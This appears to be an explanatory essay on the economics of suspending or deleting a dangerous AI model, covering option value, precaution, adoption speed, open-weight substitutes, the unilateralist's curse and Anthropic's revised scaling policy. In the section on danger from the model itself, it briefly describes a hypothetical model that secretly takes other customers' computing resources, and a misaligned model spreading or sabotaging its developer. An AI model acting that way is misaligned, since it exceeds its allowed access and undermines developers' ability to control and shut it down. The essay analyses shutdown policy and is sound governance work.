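The US government reversed its order against Claude Fable 5. Deleting the weights would have been irreversible, as would some of the harm an attacker might have done with the model while it stayed online. Economists have studied choices with irreversible consequences since the 1970s, beginning with decisions about forests and wild valleys.

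### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government could dam a wild valley. The dam would bring a net benefit of 1 this decade. Next decade it would bring either a net benefit of 10 or a net loss of 8, with equal probability, depending on how much people come to value the valley. Building now has an expected value of 2, made up of 1 this decade and an expected 1 next decade, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. But if the government waits ten years and builds only if the dam would then bring a net benefit, it has a half chance of gaining 10 and otherwise gets nothing, for an expected value of 5.

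*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) both made this argument. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. He called this the *irreversibility effect*.

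*Quasi-option value* is Arrow and Fisher's name for the extra value a choice has because it lets people act on what they learn later. If the government waited ten years but learned nothing, a dam next decade would be worth only 1 on average. Learning raises that to 5, so the quasi-option value is 4. According to an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, this value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Without that opportunity, the government would gain nothing by giving up this decade's benefit.

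Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should stop waiting and commit itself once further delay would cost more than the information it expects to gain is worth.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a general theory of investment on similar reasoning in a 1994 textbook. They compare the opportunity to invest to a financial option, such as the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up this right, so the project has to be worth enough to make up for losing it. The same applies to shutting something down. The owner of a copper mine that would be expensive to reopen may sensibly run it at a loss for a while, in case the price of copper recovers. A difficult restart can therefore be a reason to keep an AI service running.

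Dixit and Pindyck's option value is broader than Arrow and Fisher's. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* splits Dixit and Pindyck's value into the value of new information and a gain from postponing that would exist even without uncertainty. A company that delays an expensive shutdown by a year benefits from paying the cost a year later, even if it learns nothing. When an operator asks a regulator for more time, the regulator should ask what the operator expects to learn.

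### Continue, suspend or delete?

A small example with invented numbers shows how these ideas apply to an AI service that many people use. It has two periods and five assumptions:

- The service is worth 10 to its users in each period.
- There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If so, running it in the first period does harm of L.
- After the first period everyone knows whether it is dangerous, even if the operator has suspended it.
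- Stopping the service has a one-off disruption cost of D.
- If the operator suspends a service that turns out to be safe, restarting it recovers only a share r of its value, because some users have left or rebuilt their work around something else.

If the operator continues, users get 10 in the first period, minus an expected harm of 0.1L. In the second period, there is a 90% chance that the service is safe and users get another 10, and a 10% chance that the operator has to stop it and users lose D. If the operator suspends the service, users lose D immediately and have a 90% chance of getting 10r later. If the operator deletes the weights, users lose D and get nothing later.

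| Choice | Expected value | L = 200, D = 5, r = 0.8 | L = 200, D = 5, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 19 − 0.1L − 0.1D | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Suspend | 9r − D | 2.2 | −5 |
| Delete | −D | −5 | −5 |

Suspension is the best choice if a restart recovers 80% of the value. If it recovers nothing, suspension is no better than deletion, and the operator should keep the system running even though the danger is the same.

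We can also ask how large the harm must be to justify a suspension. Suspending is better than continuing when

L > 190 − 90r + 9D

With a disruption cost of 5, the harm has to exceed 163 to justify a suspension if a restart recovers 80% of the value, and 235 if it recovers nothing. If people come to depend on the service more and the disruption cost rises to 20, the threshold at 80% recovery rises to 298. Disruption raises the threshold this much because a suspension is certain to cause it, whereas continuing causes it only if the service proves dangerous.

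An operator can lower the threshold in advance. Reducing the disruption cost by 1 or raising the recoverable share by a tenth lowers the threshold by 9. An operator that maintains a fallback and a way to restart can therefore rationally stop the service on weaker evidence.

### Does irreversible harm deserve extra weight?

In this example, L includes the whole loss from a dangerous system, however long it lasts. Adding a further penalty because nobody can undo the harm would count the same loss twice. Quasi-option value is about losing choices, so it does not justify that penalty.

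To see where the option value lies, suppose that a dangerous service would do the same harm again if it ran in the second period. We can then compare what each choice is worth with and without the chance to learn, again with L = 200, D = 5 and r = 0.8:

| First choice | Nobody learns the truth | Everyone learns the truth | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | −15 | −1.5 | 13.5 |
| Suspend | −5 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
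| Delete | −5 | −5 | 0 |

If nobody learns anything during a suspension, restarting the service is too risky, so suspending is worth no more than deleting. Learning adds 7.2, which is the quasi-option value of keeping the weights. This is a strong argument for suspending rather than deleting, unless the stored copy is itself a serious danger.

However, information is worth even more if the operator continues the service, because the operator can then stop a dangerous service or keep a safe one at full value. The value of information is therefore not a reason to choose suspension over continuing. Suspension is still the better choice in this example, but only because the expected harm in the first period is so large.

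### When better information makes people less cautious

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) models a decision-maker who chooses once, receives a signal about the future, and then chooses again. Epstein asks how the first choice changes if the signal will be more informative. If the first choice is all-or-nothing and one option leaves nothing to decide later, better information can never make that option more attractive. Deleting an AI model is an option of this kind, because nobody can act on good news about the model once it no longer exists.

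The result is less certain when people choose how much to do. Epstein's test uses the best expected payoff available after a given first choice, as a function of what people then believe. If x is how much they preserve at first, the test concerns the extra payoff from preserving slightly more:

- If this extra payoff is a convex function of beliefs, meaning that it curves upwards, better future information leads people to preserve more.
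- If it is concave, curving downwards, they preserve less.
- If it is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the information.

The choice of how much farmland to pave for highways passes the test, so a planner who expects better information should pave less now. The choice of how much to save may not pass. Someone who will soon know more about investment returns has a reason to save more now, so that they have money to invest when the news comes. But the information also makes them better off in future, which is a reason to spend more now. Epstein finds that the reason to spend is stronger if the person's relative risk aversion, a standard measure of dislike for proportional gambles, is above 1. At exactly 1, the information doesn't change how much they should save.

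Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) find a similar condition for a product that may cause damage later, such as a toxic substance. The prospect of scientific progress justifies using less of it now only if people's *prudence* (how strongly uncertainty makes them save) is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. For the preferences in Epstein's savings example, this again means relative risk aversion must be below 1. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible".

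*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to caution. It argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The effect holds whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility.

For an AI system, these results matter mostly for partial measures, such as limiting the number of customers or how much they can use the system. An operator that expects better safety research next year might reasonably allow more use now, because it expects to correct mistakes sooner. It can't assume that the prospect of better research calls for a tighter limit today.

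### Stopping has irreversible costs too

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. But a policy to reduce pollution also has costs that nobody can recover, such as the price of new equipment, which is a reason to wait.

In his main example, a government can pay $2 billion once to end the emission of a pollutant. On average this prevents $2.5 billion of damage, so a standard analysis recommends paying now. In ten years, however, the government will know whether the pollutant does $10 or $30 of damage per ton each year, and only the higher figure would justify the policy. Waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion in policy costs and adds $1.24 billion of damage, so it comes out slightly ahead. Pindyck then changes one assumption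 at a time:

| Assumption | Gain from waiting ten years | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | $87 million | Wait |
| The pollutant disappears half as fast | −$162 million | Act now |
| The damage will be $0 or $40 per ton | $506 million | Wait |
| The government can recover 90% of the cost if it reverses the policy | −$98 million | Act now |

Acting early is better when the damage lasts longer and when the policy is more reversible. The recoverable share of the cost works much like r in the AI service example. If the government could recover less than 62.5% of the cost, it would save too little to reverse the policy, even after learning that the pollutant was fairly harmless. The policy would then be permanent in practice, even if it were legally temporary.

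In Pindyck's third case, the average damage stays the same but the range widens, which makes waiting more attractive. The government was already going to act if the news was bad, so its decision depends on how much it would regret an unnecessary policy if the news was good. Similarly, greater uncertainty about an AI system does not by itself justify stopping it. The case for stopping is stronger if the uncertainty also raises the average estimate of the harm, as it often does when the new possibilities are mostly bad.

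Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that the irreversible cost of policy often has a larger effect than the irreversible damage. He revisits this result for a case in which society can avoid a tipping point that would trigger irreversible damage. Some dangers from AI may be closer to this case than to Pindyck's, in which a pollutant builds up slowly and a government that acts a year late loses only a little. A company that suspends a model the day after someone steals its weights is too late to prevent the theft.

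Disruption is the main irreversible harm from stopping a widely used AI system. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change in society "practically irreversible" if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. It notes that a technology can cause such a change by becoming so embedded in society that people's lives depend on it. Irreversibility is then a reason not to stop the technology now, but it was also a reason to be careful before people became so dependent.

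### Precaution against catastrophe

Some people think expected values are the wrong guide when the harm could be catastrophic. Under a *precautionary principle*, governments should act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it is real. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to broad versions because precautions have risks too. A government that had to prevent every possible harm could neither leave a hospital's AI system running nor switch it off.

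In a 2006 article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein proposed narrower principles. For irreversible harm, he drew on the reasoning about option value to argue that governments should be willing to pay something to keep choices open. For catastrophic harm, he wanted regulators to take even unlikely disasters seriously and count all their consequences, including the social disorder that might follow. They could also pay for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. If nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein allowed that it may sometimes be appropriate to use *maximin*, a rule that picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

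The economist John Harsanyi criticized maximin with the example of a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull one in New York and a much better one in Chicago. The worst outcome of taking the better job is dying in a plane crash on the way, so maximin recommends the dull job, however safe the flight is.

The AI service raises the same problem. Suppose the service has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, and the possible harm is only 20. Continuing is worth almost 20, while suspending is worth about 3. Maximin still recommends suspension, because the worst outcome of suspending is −5 and the worst outcome of continuing is −15.

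The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only for cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. He also requires the threats to be realistic.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for a system that many people depend on. Someone who uses an AI model to write party invitations can easily give it up, but a patient whose hospital uses the model to detect dangerous drug combinations cannot. If stopping could kill people, the worst outcome of a shutdown might also be unacceptable. Regulators would then still have to compare the probabilities, however rough. Sunstein's principle is most helpful when a disaster is plausible and a short suspension would do little harm, as with a model that is three days old.

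### Adopting a technology that may be hard to give up

Much of the economic work on AI is about how fast society should adopt a dangerous technology, which affects how hard a later shutdown will be. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If so, some sectors that have adopted it will not be able to switch back.

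Before a disaster, a sector should use the new technology only if its present gain exceeds the expected loss from being trapped:

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Qₒ and Qₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, gₒ and gₙ are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is how quickly it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. δ is the damage per unit of the new technology's quality, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The terms in brackets add the old technology's lost output to all the later damage, then subtract what the new technology would still produce.

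As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, and more sectors should adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is usually best to adopt slowly at first and speed up only when society is fairly sure the technology is safe.

They also find that society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if the damage from a disaster would be large. Suppose the new technology is 20% more productive than the old one today, and a disaster would do damage worth twice the new technology's output. Suppose also that society discounts the future at 5% a year and the old technology improves by 1% a year. If the new technology improves by 2% a year, a sector should adopt it only if the annual risk of being trapped in a disaster is below 0.31%. If it improves by 4%, the limit falls to 0.14%. The limit falls because a more capable technology can do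 more damage, and because a short delay loses only a small part of the benefits when most of them lie far in the future.

An uneventful period may justify less confidence than people expect. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster and that, if one is coming, it will take ten years on average. Five years without trouble should reduce the 10% to about 6%. If a disaster would take fifty years on average, the same five years should reduce it only to about 9%. An operator that points to a good safety record therefore has to show that a danger would probably have appeared by now.

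Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports a slow introduction more than a shutdown. In the model, a sector that adopted at the right time has no reason to switch back unless a disaster happens, because each year without one makes a disaster seem less likely. But companies adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage, so a regulator may find the technology already in use where it should not be. The model makes early adoption easy to correct because sectors can switch back at no cost before a disaster. In practice, the regulator would also have to weigh the disruption of switching back.

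When a regulator cannot set a different tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk is low enough. This would work well for hospitals that have not yet adopted an AI system. But if hospitals have depended on one for years, a ban may do the most damage in the same sector where a disaster would be worst.

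### What if only use reveals the danger?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger simply because time passes. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people discover harm only through use, so they learn nothing by delaying, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice the harm.

Gans's model has two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, does damage of 5 if it is harmful, and a benefit in the second period counts for 90% as much as one in the first. Without any learning, society should adopt AI if the probability of harm is below 20%. If adoption is reversible, society can try AI for one period and keep it only if it proves harmless, so full adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of 32%. (This figure follows from Gans's payoffs. The general formula in his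 manuscript would give 46%, but it appears to contain a sign error.) If adoption is irreversible, society should adopt AI fully at once only if the probability is below about 12%. Above that, it should adopt only partly at first, if at all.

Faster adoption is more attractive when it can be reversed, because people can correct a mistake. But Gans assumes in this case that people can stop using the technology without losing anything. A company relies on this assumption when it justifies a fast release by promising to withdraw the model if necessary.

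In the earlier example, suspending the service was worth 2.2 because everyone learned, while it was offline, whether it was dangerous. If people can learn this only by running the service, suspending it is worth −5, the same as deleting it, and continuing is better at −1.5. Suspending is better than continuing only if the operator has at least a 49% chance of finding out while the service is off.

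Some dangers are easier than others to study while an AI system is shut down. Testers can look for ways around a model's safeguards while the public has no access to it, and Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable 5 by testing it. Investigators can also study records of past use. But no laboratory test will fully show whether years of relying on a model make doctors worse at diagnosis, or what happens when a million people confide in the same AI companion.

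A limited trial may be better than either stopping the service completely or continuing it in full. If the operator keeps the service running for a tenth of its users and this reveals the danger, the trial is worth about 1.8, compared with −1.5 for continuing in full. Here I assume that both harm and disruption rise in proportion to the number of users. If a danger appears only in mass use, the trial would probably miss it and would still disrupt most users.

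*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people can learn about both by using it and as time passes. The company knows more about the danger than the regulator, but it also cares less about the harm or gains more from success than the regulator does. The paper's solution is for the regulator to cap how far the company may expand the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself, and changes it as it learns more.

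Below the cap, the company can choose its own pace without penalty. If it goes more slowly than the rules allow, it probably has private information that makes caution worthwhile, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can safely let it. Of all the rules they consider, this one gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator knows neither how the company learns nor exactly what it wants. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, it is also the only rule with that guarantee that a regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

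Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a company can never scale back a technology once it has expanded, so their result does not show when to switch off a system. But their rule would help with Collingridge's dilemma, because fewer people would depend on a system by the time the evidence arrived. Time may also allow researchers to reduce the danger, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if it does, even if harm becomes harder to mitigate as the technology grows.

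### Unknown probabilities and stops that never end

Nobody knows the probability that a new AI system is dangerous as precisely as the 10% in the example suggests. With the original numbers, suspending the system is better than continuing if the probability is above about 8%. If experts' estimates range from 2% to 20%, the calculation can't determine which option is better.

We can still compare the losses from choosing wrongly. If the true probability is 2%, suspending the system leads to a loss about 13 higher than continuing. If it is 20%, continuing leads to a loss about 24 higher than suspending. When nobody can narrow that range, the comparison favours suspension. But if the loss from disruption is 20 instead of 5, the added loss is about 28 for a needless suspension and only about 12 for a mistaken decision to continue, so the comparison favours continuing.

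A temporary stop may also become permanent. Officials may be afraid to take responsibility for a restart, the conditions for it may keep changing, or the operator may give the machines to another model. In the example, suspension remains the best choice as long as the chance that a safe service never returns is below about 51%. But the advantage of suspending shrinks if the suspension may also fail to show whether the service is safe. With a 70% chance of finding out and a 30% chance that a service known to be safe never returns, suspending is barely better than continuing.

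Continuing relies on a similar promise, because it assumes that the operator will stop the service once everyone knows it is dangerous. If customers or shareholders prevented this, and the service did the same harm again in the second period, the value of continuing would fall from −1.5 to −20. A regulator that doubts an operator would be willing to stop later has good reason to suspend the service now.

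### Catastrophes that end all later choices

The hardest case is a disaster so large that nobody can act on what they learn from it. The information Gans hopes to gain from use would then come too late. Any estimate of the harm would also have to include everything people would have valued afterwards, and it may be wrong to subtract this from economic output as if both were sums of money. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the trade-off they assume may not hold for existential risk. They cite Charles Jones, who finds that whether to use a technology that might cause human extinction depends heavily on people's risk aversion and on whether there is a limit to how much better off more consumption can make them.

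If the harm in the example is 1,000,000 instead of 200, suspension is better whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1 in 59,000. If disruption is counted as a harm of 20 instead of 5, that threshold rises only to about 1 in 31,000. How much people depend on the service matters much less here than it did for moderate harms, unless the disruption could be catastrophic too. The decision depends almost entirely on whether the chance of disaster is closer to one in a thousand or one in a million, which nobody can measure, and on whether suspension would prevent the disaster if other companies kept similar systems running.

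## Does one operator's shutdown help if others offer the same capability?

Shutting down a dangerous model does less good if people can get the same capability elsewhere. Someone else may hold a copy of the model, which makes the shutdown incomplete, or users may move to a rival's model with similar abilities. A developer can often stop copies of its own model through contracts, but those contracts don't cover a rival's model.

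| Where the capability survives | Who can stop it | What the original developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company's copy | The cloud company | Demand a stop, if their contract allows it |
| A copy that a business partner runs | The partner, or the owner of the data centre it uses | Demand a stop, if their contract allows it |
| A stolen copy | The owner of the machines, once someone has traced it | Help investigators find it |
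| Published weights | Each person who runs them, and cloud companies for copies on their machines | Warn people and stop distributing the weights |
| A rival's closed model | The rival, or a government with power over it | Share evidence of the danger |

### Copies of the same model

Cloud copies are the easiest to stop, because the developer knows who has them. But the developer cannot itself switch off copies on a service like Bedrock, so the speed of an emergency stop depends on the developer's contract with the cloud company. Cloud companies did cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

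A developer also has to know where all the copies are. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping a record of every organisation that can use the model, how each one accesses it, which of them hold the weights, and where the model runs. Without this record, a developer could announce a shutdown and find out later that a partner's copy was still answering requests.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Researchers have proposed models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can fine-tune to bring out dangerous abilities. Either would give a developer some control over copies it no longer holds. However, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts both ideas in its lowest category of readiness, for tools without a working prototype. For now, a developer that wants to be able to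 stop a model has to keep the weights private from the start.

### How much harm does a shutdown remove?

Suppose that after a shutdown a share *s* of the harmful use moves to a substitute, and that each use of the substitute does *k* times as much harm as a use of the original. The harm that remains is *sk* times the original amount, so:

share of harm removed = 1 − sk

If 70% of the harmful use moves to a substitute that is half as harmful per use, the shutdown removes 65% of the harm. If 90% moves to a substitute that is 20% more harmful per use, total harm rises by 8%.

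A substitute may do less harm because it is less capable, or more harm because its safeguards are weaker. An open-weight model, for example, may be worse at finding software vulnerabilities than the model it replaces, but it has no operator to block requests or close an attacker's account.

Ordinary customers are a poor guide to *s*, which is a share of harmful use. In Kim's study, only 8% of the migrations with a named destination went to another company's model, but most of the programmers who migrated just wanted a working product. Someone who wants help breaking into a hospital's computers would gain nothing from a replacement that refuses, so they have a strong reason to keep looking, though less determined people may give up. The share therefore depends on who is misusing the model, and an operator may be able to estimate it from its records of past misuse.

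Substitution also changes how much harm is needed to justify a suspension. In the earlier example of the AI service, the harm was 200, above the threshold of 163. If the suspension removes only 65% of the harm, the threshold rises to 163 ÷ 0.65, or about 251, so continuing would be the better choice. This assumes that ordinary users get nothing from the substitute. If they can move to it too, they lose less from the suspension, and the threshold falls.

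### When the danger comes from the model itself

The formula works best for misuse, because people keep their harmful intentions when they change suppliers. It works less well if the model itself has dangerous goals, because users who switch don't bring those goals to the new model. If the new model has no similar flaw, *k* is close to zero, and the shutdown removes nearly all of the danger even if every user switches.

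The substitute may have the same flaw, though, especially if the same company trained it in a similar way. In a scenario invented by O'Brien and colleagues, a model secretly uses other customers' connections to get more computing power. Its developer shuts it down and refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model could behave the same way. Dependent users therefore lose what is normally their easiest fallback.

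Harm from a misaligned model may also depend little on how much people use it. Stopping 95% of the copies of a model that criminals use for fraud may prevent most of the fraud. But the remaining 5% may be enough for a misaligned model to spread or to sabotage its developer. An incomplete shutdown is therefore a much more serious failure when the model itself is the danger, while a rival's unrelated model matters less.

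### How long until open-weight models catch up?

Even if no substitute exists on the day of a shutdown, one may appear within months. Open-weight models are the hardest substitutes to stop, so the time they take to catch up roughly limits how long a developer acting alone can keep a capability unavailable.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of general capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on this index, which is about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

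Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how well a model handles unfamiliar problems.

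| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

These figures describe capabilities that open-weight models have already matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, as high as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could know how long an open-weight model would take to reach that. A dangerous skill may also spread faster or more slowly than general capability.

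The lag starts when the closed model comes out, so a shutdown achieves less the later it happens. If open-weight models take seven months to catch up, withdrawing the closed model after three days may delay wider access to a dangerous skill by almost seven months. Withdrawing it after six months may delay access by only about one month, and after a year, open-weight models have probably caught up. Shutting down a system that hospitals have relied on for years would therefore do little to prevent misuse, unless the operator has kept improving it.

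Suppose a company withdraws a new model for a year and 70% of its harmful use moves to open-weight models. These models are half as harmful per use for the first four months, then catch up and are equally harmful. The shutdown removes 65% of the harm in the first four months and 30% in the remaining eight, or about 42% over the year. If the open-weight models had caught up before the shutdown, the shutdown would remove only 30% of the harm all year.

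A few months' delay can be very useful if software companies use it to repair the vulnerabilities that a model is good at finding, or if governments use it to prepare for an attack. If nobody takes steps like these, the shutdown mostly postpones the harm. If a rival already sells a closed model with the same ability, the shutdown may not delay the harm by even a few months.

### The unilateralist's curse

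Even if most companies decide that a capability is too dangerous to offer, a single company that disagrees can make it available to everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such a company is more likely to exist than people might expect. One of the paper's examples is Australia's wild rabbits. Many people could have introduced them, but in 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so because he thought a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

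Suppose that five companies could each supply a capability that is in fact too dangerous, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%. There is therefore a 41% chance that at least one of them supplies it. With *N* companies that each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

In the paper's model, each person estimates an action's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action's harm equals one standard deviation of the error, one person alone will mistakenly go ahead about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The problem arises because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. It arises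 even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting.

A careful company can correct for this even if it cannot talk to its rivals. It should ask what it would believe if it learned that every other company had considered the same capability and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for a simple case where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A company deciding alone should act on any positive estimate. With two companies, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the curse as affecting all decision-makers, including those who make this correction.

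AI companies differ from the people in this model in two ways. They read the same research and use similar safety tests, so their mistakes are not independent. If all five companies always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong decision would stay at 10%. A company also gains customers when its rivals withdraw a product, so it has an incentive to believe that its own is safe. The 41% illustrates how the risk can grow with the number of companies, but it is not a forecast.

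### Too many people who can order a stop

The same reasoning applies when any one member of a group can block something. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If a developer, a cloud company, two regulators and a court can each shut down a safe AI system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them shuts it down. With ten bodies, the chance is 65%.

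More bodies also make it less likely that a real danger goes unnoticed. Suppose that each body has a 30% chance of missing a danger that is really there. The rule for combining their judgements then makes a large difference:

| Who can order a stop | Chance of stopping a safe system | Chance of failing to stop a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of five bodies | 41% | 0.2% |
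| A majority of five bodies | 0.9% | 16% |

For a new model with few dependent users, letting any of the five order a stop may be worth the false alarms. For a system that hospitals use every day, a needless shutdown could do a great deal of harm, and this rule carries a 41% chance of one. A majority vote nearly eliminates needless shutdowns, but it misses more real dangers and takes longer, which matters if an attack is under way.

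Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo a decision, though they may waste resources by repeatedly reversing each other. If one authority suspends a service and another restores it, people who depend on it may have to pay to switch each time.

The unilateralist's curse is not a reason for a company to keep its own model running if rivals can still supply the same capability, because withdrawing the model does not decide the matter for everyone. It does so only if the company's users have no alternative.

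History also gives some reason to value people who act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has usually been beneficial, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have made past outcomes better. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed publication. They also suggest that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. An employee or a small regulator may be right about a dangerous AI system when everyone else is wrong, so a rule against acting alone should still leave them a way to be heard.

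### "Others will do it anyway"

Companies often argue that stopping alone is pointless because their rivals will carry on. Anthropic relied on this argument when it weakened a prominent safety promise in 2026. The promise was mostly about training and releasing new models, but the argument applies equally to withdrawing a model already in use.

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had implied that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, says the promise was always conditional. The policy's first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to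 reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Many readers nevertheless thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, argues that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

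Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could do or greatly speed up the work of large, leading research teams. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it contains the risk equally well. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This leaves unclear what Anthropic would do if it discovered a serious danger while a less careful rival was close behind.

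In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, describes a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that its models might help novices make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused alone in such a situation would probably appear to be raising a false alarm, though he accepts that a unilateral pause to "sound the alarm" might one day be the best option.

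### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a shutdown can change what others do. A company that gives up revenue because its product is dangerous is more believable than one that publishes a warning and keeps selling. Williams and Freund argue that a pause could have pushed governments and other companies towards a common solution. They don't expect the same reaction to Anthropic admitting in a report that a risk is unacceptable and then carrying on.

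Karnofsky's grey zone is a problem for this reply, but more for general worries than for specific ones. If a developer withdraws a model because attackers have used it to break into a power company, other developers can check whether their own models would help with the same kind of attack. But if it withdraws a model over a suspicion it cannot demonstrate, rivals may conclude that it is too cautious or has commercial problems.

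Another reply is that a developer is responsible for what it supplies, so it should not supply a dangerous capability just because somebody else would. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man who has just said he will murder someone cannot excuse himself by saying that the shop next door sells knives too. But the operator of a widely used system is also responsible for the patients and businesses that would suffer if it stopped. Responsibility is therefore a strong reason to refuse a clearly dangerous request, but a weaker reason to shut down the whole service if this would prevent almost no harm.

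Suppose five companies offer the same dangerous capability and attackers can move freely between them. If one company shut down, attackers would switch to the others and none of the harm would be removed, but if all five shut down, all of it would be. So a company can't justify doing nothing just by showing that its own shutdown would be useless, because it may still be able to help bring about a joint one.

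Conditional promises like Anthropic's could help. If each company promises to stop when the others do, none of them has to fear being the only one to stop. But companies need to be able to check on each other, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. If every company waits for proof that the others are safe, they may all continue.

Rivals may also copy the weaker promise. Eleven other companies have adopted similar safety frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use the change as an excuse to lower their own standards. They also say a company that blames a collective problem should press harder for regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to the company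 itself. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break.

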